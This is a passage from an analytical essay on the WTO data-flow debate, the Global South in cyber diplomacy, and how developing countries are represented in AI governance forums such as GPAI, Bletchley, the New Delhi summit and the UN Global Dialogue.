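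In October 2023 the United States withdrew its own WTO proposals for free data flows and against forced disclosure of source code. It said it needed "policy space", the argument developing countries had used against it for years. In his sovereignty article, Basu presents this as a welcome change that followed pressure from labour activists and progressive politicians who wanted to regulate large technology companies.

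Sukumar and Basu (2025) argue in *The China Gambit* that the United States also wanted freedom to restrict data flows to China. In 2024 Biden ordered limits on the sale of Americans' sensitive data to "countries of concern", and Congress passed a law to force the sale of TikTok. Meanwhile, the United States promoted "trusted" data flows through seven informal initiatives, including the G7, the Quad (the United States, Australia, Japan and India) and partnerships with Africa and Latin America.

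Statements by US officials support the argument. Katherine Tai, then the US trade representative, defended the WTO withdrawal by saying that data that flows into China does not flow back out. The evidence from the initiatives is weaker. Three of the seven have no defined programme on data flows, and the one with the EU does not focus on China. The authors also write that a G7 statement on trusted data came only days before the WTO withdrawal, but their timeline puts the statement in May and the withdrawal in October. They accept that competition policy and workers' rights may have mattered too.

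The withdrawal is difficult to judge by Basu's test. It may help the US government control its largest companies, but it also gives the world's most powerful state more freedom to act against a rival. The argument came from developing countries, but that alone does not make the withdrawal a challenge to dominant power.

Informal agreements leave developing countries free to make their own laws, but they move the discussion away from the WTO, where one member can block a deal, as India did with an agreement on investment. Other countries can decline to join an informal initiative that the United States designs, but they have no comparable veto. Sukumar and Basu do not recommend how developing countries should respond.

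Basu addresses his recommendation on this subject to the US government. In a May 2025 essay, which Feldstein summarises, he urged the Trump administration not to abandon "digital solidarity", the Biden administration's name for its cooperation with partners on technology. He argued that if the United States wants to reduce China's influence in developing countries, it should support projects that both appeal to those countries and serve American interests. But he and Sukumar also describe digital solidarity as a way to build coalitions that keep out Chinese technology. A developing country that wants to buy from both the United States and China may feel pressed to choose between them.

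### Conditions for lasting influence

Barrinha and Basu say that the Global South's influence in cyber diplomacy will depend on three things:

- whether its governments are consistent about development and rights, including in how they govern the internet at home
- whether they can keep working with several partners despite pressure from Washington or Beijing
- whether emerging powers such as India, Brazil and Indonesia act for the wider developing world or only for themselves and the governments in office

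They do not say whether any country meets these conditions. The first condition partly addresses the worry about repression, since a government that asks for fairer rules abroad while shutting down the internet at home would not meet it.

India's record on the third condition is mixed. Its proposed cybersecurity portal could help many poorer countries, but India took no recorded position when other developing countries defended human rights safeguards in the cybercrime talks. Basu's advice has often put India first. In *Sovereignty in a 'Datafied' World* (2021), he says India's challenge is to shape data rules so that they protect its citizens and improve its reputation. These aims may or may not fit the interests of Kenya or Laos.

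China raises the same problem on a larger scale. It issues joint statements with the G77, but Barrinha and Basu think it also wants developing countries to see the world as it does. They say the Global South's strength will come neither from moving between Washington and Beijing nor from "being orchestrated through New Delhi or Brasilia". The G77 and the African Group give smaller states a place to agree on joint positions, but the article does not discuss how they could restrain a larger member that claims to speak for them.

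Barrinha and Basu want developing countries to firmly defend their own security and development. This could also divide them, because a country that exports digital services may want freer data flows than one that is trying to protect new local companies. Barrinha and Basu are unsure whether "Global South" will remain a useful term in cyber diplomacy or be replaced by terms that better describe these differences.

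## Are developing countries under-represented in AI governance?

Basu has not published a count of who takes part in AI forums, so the evidence here comes from the UN, think tanks and other researchers, whose conclusions he may not share. It shows that developing countries had few seats in the early forums and now have many more. It is less clear whether they have gained much control over what the forums discuss or agree on.

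"Representation" can mean at least four things:

- **Membership:** a country has the right to take part.
- **Attendance:** its delegates actually come.
- **Control of the agenda:** it helps decide what the forum discusses.
- **Influence on the text:** the final document reflects what it asked for.

A country can have one of these without the others. India, for example, was a founding member of GPAI but had no vote on the OECD principles on which GPAI is based.

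### Four forums compared

| | GPAI at its launch, 2020 | Bletchley summit, 2023 | New Delhi summit, February 2026 | UN Global Dialogue, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | 14 countries and the EU | None; Britain chose the guests | None; the public could also attend | All 193 UN member states |
| Attendance | The founders | 28 countries; about 100 people | Delegations from more than 100 countries and organisations; about 600,000 people | 163 countries; more than 3,000 people |
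| Agenda | The founding governments and an expert steering committee | Britain | India | Co-chairs from El Salvador and Estonia, after consultations |
| Final text | A founding statement based on the OECD principles | A declaration that all 28 countries signed | A declaration with 92 signatories by March | A summary by the two co-chairs |

The G77 and China make up about two-thirds of the UN's members, which gives a rough standard for judging GPAI and Bletchley. Two of the 14 countries at GPAI's launch, India and Singapore, belonged to this group. The founders also included Mexico, which had left the G77 when it joined the OECD, but no African country. At Bletchley, 12 of the 28 countries belonged to the group, including Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. Developing countries were therefore badly under-represented in GPAI and somewhat less so at Bletchley, although the 12 include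 rich states such as Singapore and Saudi Arabia.

The headcounts are less useful. In *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, Alanoca and Okolo (2026) compare New Delhi's 600,000 recorded participants with just over 1,000 in Paris and 100 at Bletchley. But New Delhi admitted the general public, and most participants there probably lived in India, so the total doesn't show how many came from Malawi or Bolivia.

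Sources also disagree about attendance at the UN Dialogue. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page counts delegations from 163 countries. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives the same number, along with more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 organisations. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports nearly 170 states and more than 4,200 people, while *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports more than 170 countries. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, write that all 193 member states took part, but 193 is the number entitled to attend. The UN's own figure is probably the safest, and it means that about 84 per cent of members took part and 30 did not.

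Some of those 30 may have stayed away because of the cost. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, points out that the first two sessions are in Geneva and New York, where visas and logistics can keep delegates out. It wants a developing country to host the third session, but there may not be one, because the Dialogue's current mandate covers only one more session, in May 2027.

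Developing countries had more say over the agenda at the UN than at Bletchley, where the British government chose to focus on the most advanced models. Preparations for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance lasted six months and drew more than 1,500 written submissions. In January 2026 the G77 and China raised their members' lack of digital infrastructure, connectivity and skills, and "bridging the AI divide" became one of the Dialogue's four themes. One of the co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador, said many states had been eager "to finally have a say", according to the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The co-chairs for 2027 come from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis.

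It is harder to tell who influenced the Dialogue's final text. The co-chairs' summary, as the United Nations' *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page describes it, found agreement in four areas:

- AI could help development if governments also deal with its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
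- Governments must protect human rights, and especially children, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government or company can govern AI alone.

The point about gaps closely matches what the G77 had asked for, but the UN's leadership was asking for much the same, so the match does not prove that the G77 had any influence. The emphasis on human rights came from elsewhere. According to EJIL: Talk!, the G77 and China did not mention human rights in their statement to the Dialogue, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay did in theirs. Japan left them out too, so the division was not simply between rich and poor countries. The summary does not commit anyone to pay for computing power or training.

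Developing countries have a visible place on the UN's new scientific panel. The General Assembly approved its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The panel then elected Maria Ressa of the Philippines as co-chair alongside Yoshua Bengio of Canada. However, the co-chairs chose not to make policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's evidence.

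### The 118 countries outside

*Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries were party to all of them, and 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, were party to none.

The choice of initiatives affects both numbers. One of the seven was a statement by G7 ministers, so only the G7 countries could have been party to all of them. The advisory body also left out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions on AI from 2024, all of which included developing countries. The figure of 118 therefore means only that these countries were outside a group of initiatives led mostly by wealthy countries, not that they had no part in any international work on AI.

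The number of UN members that are party to no AI governance initiative has almost certainly fallen since 2024, though nobody appears to have repeated the count. That year, 75 members were party to at least one of the initiatives counted and 118 were party to none. Even if all 75 signed the New Delhi declaration, at least 17 of its 92 signatories must have come from the other 118, or slightly fewer if the list includes bodies such as the European Union. About 100 UN members had still not signed by March 2026.

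The UN Dialogue gave every country a forum, but it would not change the original count, which excluded UN initiatives. GPAI has grown too slowly to reduce that count much.

Developing countries have also joined new groups led by the United States or China. According to Tanner and colleagues, 29 countries signed an agreement in July 2026 to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed. Speakers at a Brookings meeting said few of the 29 were African. Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and minerals, has 24 signatories, including Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama. A new count that included these groups would show fewer countries left out, although some of the new members may have joined mainly to keep their access to American models or Chinese technology.

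### Rules from developing regions

Counts of seats in global forums don't include the rules that developing countries write for themselves. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) covers both. It uses "Global Majority" for countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have experienced economic marginalisation and whose people have been treated as racial minorities. This descriptive study reviews national and regional AI policies, compares several with the EU's AI Act and the OECD principles, and lists which Global Majority countries have joined the main international texts.

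Few Global Majority countries have joined AI governance initiatives outside the UN system. Okolo and Raji name four that are OECD members (Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico) and five others that adhere to the OECD's AI principles (Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Peru and Uruguay). No Global Majority country had signed the Council of Europe's AI convention by July 2025, but Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay had helped to negotiate it, so counting signatures understates their involvement.

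Regional work is much broader. The 55-member African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in July 2024, and 49 of its members endorsed an Africa Declaration on AI in Kigali in April 2025. The strategy treats environmental damage and the loss of African knowledge and culture as AI risks in their own right. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published a guide with templates that companies can use to assess risk. Pacific island states have done less on AI so far, though Fiji plans a national framework by 2027.

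Okolo and Raji want developing countries to help start the work on agreements, not just sign them "after they have been drafted". They recommend rotating leadership, regional centres of expertise and money for travel and research. They do not measure how much influence any country had on a text, so their review is stronger evidence about membership than about influence.

A Cambridge project studied a larger set of documents and reached a more hopeful conclusion. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) reports on 1,041 policy documents covering ten years. Turbov says they come from nine international bodies but names only eight, including the UN, the OECD, NATO, the G20, ASEAN and the African Union. The project found that most of these bodies had similar priorities, such as accountability for algorithms, data protection, retraining workers, and using AI in health and climate policy. Turbov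 and his colleagues had expected to find the bodies split by competition between the United States and China.

The bodies pursue these aims in different ways. On transparency, ASEAN wants people to know when an AI system affects a decision about them. The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) relies on officials to make the final decision, while the African Union wants explanations that make sense in local cultures. Turbov calls this "functional equivalence" and argues that governments can cooperate without identical rules. He also thinks Western policymakers have overlooked how much influence ASEAN gains by hosting talks with the United States, China and India on its own terms.

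Turbov says the bodies' priorities converged because they faced the same problems, without their having to negotiate a common position. He does not explain in his article how the team measured convergence, and some of it could come from copying, since the OECD principles have been widely used as a model. Okolo and Raji, for example, find that ASEAN's seven principles resemble the OECD's. Regional bodies are clearly building their own governance, but they sometimes build on existing principles.

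### Did safety crowd out development?

The Bletchley summit concentrated on possible future risks from the most advanced models, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The AI Now Institute argues that the early summits' commitments cover a narrow set of such risks and pay far less attention to AI's present effects on work, competition and children. The South Centre complains that the growing number of high-level AI meetings has pushed aside many developing countries' priorities. Those priorities often start with basic internet access. Okolo and Raji cite figures that put internet use at 27 per cent in low-income countries and 67 per cent worldwide.

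Most of the work agreed at Bletchley did concern safety. The declaration welcomed policies to help developing countries build AI capacity, but its plans for further cooperation were about frontier risks. China also signed the declaration, and some of the strongest critics of the summit's focus, including the AI Now Institute, are in the West, so it is less accurate to call these risks a purely Western concern.

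One reply to the complaint is that safety work also protects developing countries. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) points out that many countries depend on AI that they neither develop nor fully control. Few of them can test it thoroughly, so they benefit when someone else does. The UN panel's preliminary report covers problems that are not confined to rich countries, including sexual deepfakes, AI-generated images of child abuse and the lack of good ways to evaluate AI agents.

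Some AI safety work also supports development. In New Delhi, AI companies promised to improve how they test models in different languages and cultures. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in a language its developers tested less, so a user in Ethiopia or Nepal could gain more from this work than one in London. But safety testing will not provide internet access, and a government with two or three technology diplomats may have to choose which meetings to attend.

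In the UN consultations, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Tanner and colleagues. This does not show that developing countries care less about safety, because the results do not separate rich countries from poor ones. Campaigners in developing countries may well have put safety first.

Another reply is that a wider agenda makes agreement harder. The UN panel's report estimates that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. A deal on frontier models between these two governments could cover about 90 per cent of that power. On this argument, talks about frontier risk should stay narrow and leave development to other forums. Basu and Sherman made a similar case for small groups in 2020, though it concerned GPAI and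 5G.

The summits give this argument only limited support. The 2025 Paris statement covered inclusion and the digital divide as well as risk, and the United States and Britain refused to sign it. According to Arab News' *Global AI governance at a crossroads*, they said it lacked "operational clarity" and did not adequately address national security. But a year later the United States signed the New Delhi declaration, which was even broader. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while still opposing formal global governance. A broad text can evidently win American support if it imposes few obligations. Bletchley's narrower agenda did not produce binding rules either.

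Chatham House proposes that smaller coalitions work on shared problems and link their results through the UN. It favors Costa Rica's suggestion of "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, which would include common terms, comparable risk categories and compatible systems for reporting incidents. This could save a company in Kenya or Vietnam from paying for separate certification in every market. Chatham House accepts that it would not limit what American or Chinese companies build.

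### Attendance and power in New Delhi

The New Delhi summit is the best test so far of whether a developing country can change the agenda by hosting. India organised it around seven themes, including wider access to AI resources, skills, science and economic growth. ISAS, a research institute in Singapore, says this emphasis on "democratisation" helped India to resist a system in which advanced economies make the rules. The South Centre thinks the summit made developing countries' needs central to the discussion. The UN also used the summit to consult people from developing countries about its Dialogue.

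The outcomes of the New Delhi AI summit were mostly voluntary. They included a charter on access to AI resources, a collection of successful uses of AI that other countries could copy, and a network of scientific institutions. At the summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion fund for skills, data and computing power in developing countries, but the fund was only a proposal and depended on voluntary contributions. Digital Watch's *The New Delhi AI Summit between inclusion and fragmentation* reports Marília Maciel's argument that many of India's priorities ended up in working groups and voluntary schemes because governments would not make strong political commitments.

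Many campaigners came to New Delhi but had little influence on the decisions. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "participation paradox". Hickok earlier wrote with Basu about AI and cyber policy. The paper credits India for expert groups, accredited events and a programme that included civil society, but the organisers kept civil society out on the day the prime minister spoke to heads of state and company executives. The summits also have no permanent secretariat and no system for checking whether anyone keeps their promises. Alanoca and Okolo add that the dates clashed with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept some people away.

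This criticism is partly about inequality between governments and campaigners rather than between countries. Campaigners from India or Kenya can lack influence even when a developing country's government runs the meeting. The Indian government did gain power in New Delhi, because it chose the themes and decided who could enter which room.

Brazil's experience is better evidence of whether other developing countries also gained. President Lula went to the India summit to argue for multilateral governance, and Brazil had chaired the BRICS group in 2025 when the group's leaders called for the UN to lead on global AI rules. Dias (2026), in *How Brazil's AI Governance Vision Got Sidelined at the India Summit*, reports that the summit's final declaration mentioned neither the UN nor "multilateralism". It called instead for international cooperation and "multistakeholder engagement". Lula signed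 it, reportedly with reluctance.

Brazil and India also disagreed about technology companies. According to 9DASHLINE's *India’s AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility*, Brazil wants rights-based regulation and clearer duties for large firms, while India treats the same firms as "essential infrastructure". India also joined Pax Silica, which was negotiated without Brazil. The New Delhi summit therefore gave one large developing country, India, control of the agenda but gave another, Brazil, little influence over the text.

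India's agenda may not last, since Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. The United Arab Emirates has said it will host in 2028, but Hickok and colleagues noted in March that this was not confirmed. They worry that fewer researchers and campaigners from developing countries will attend the Geneva summit unless the organisers make a special effort to include them.
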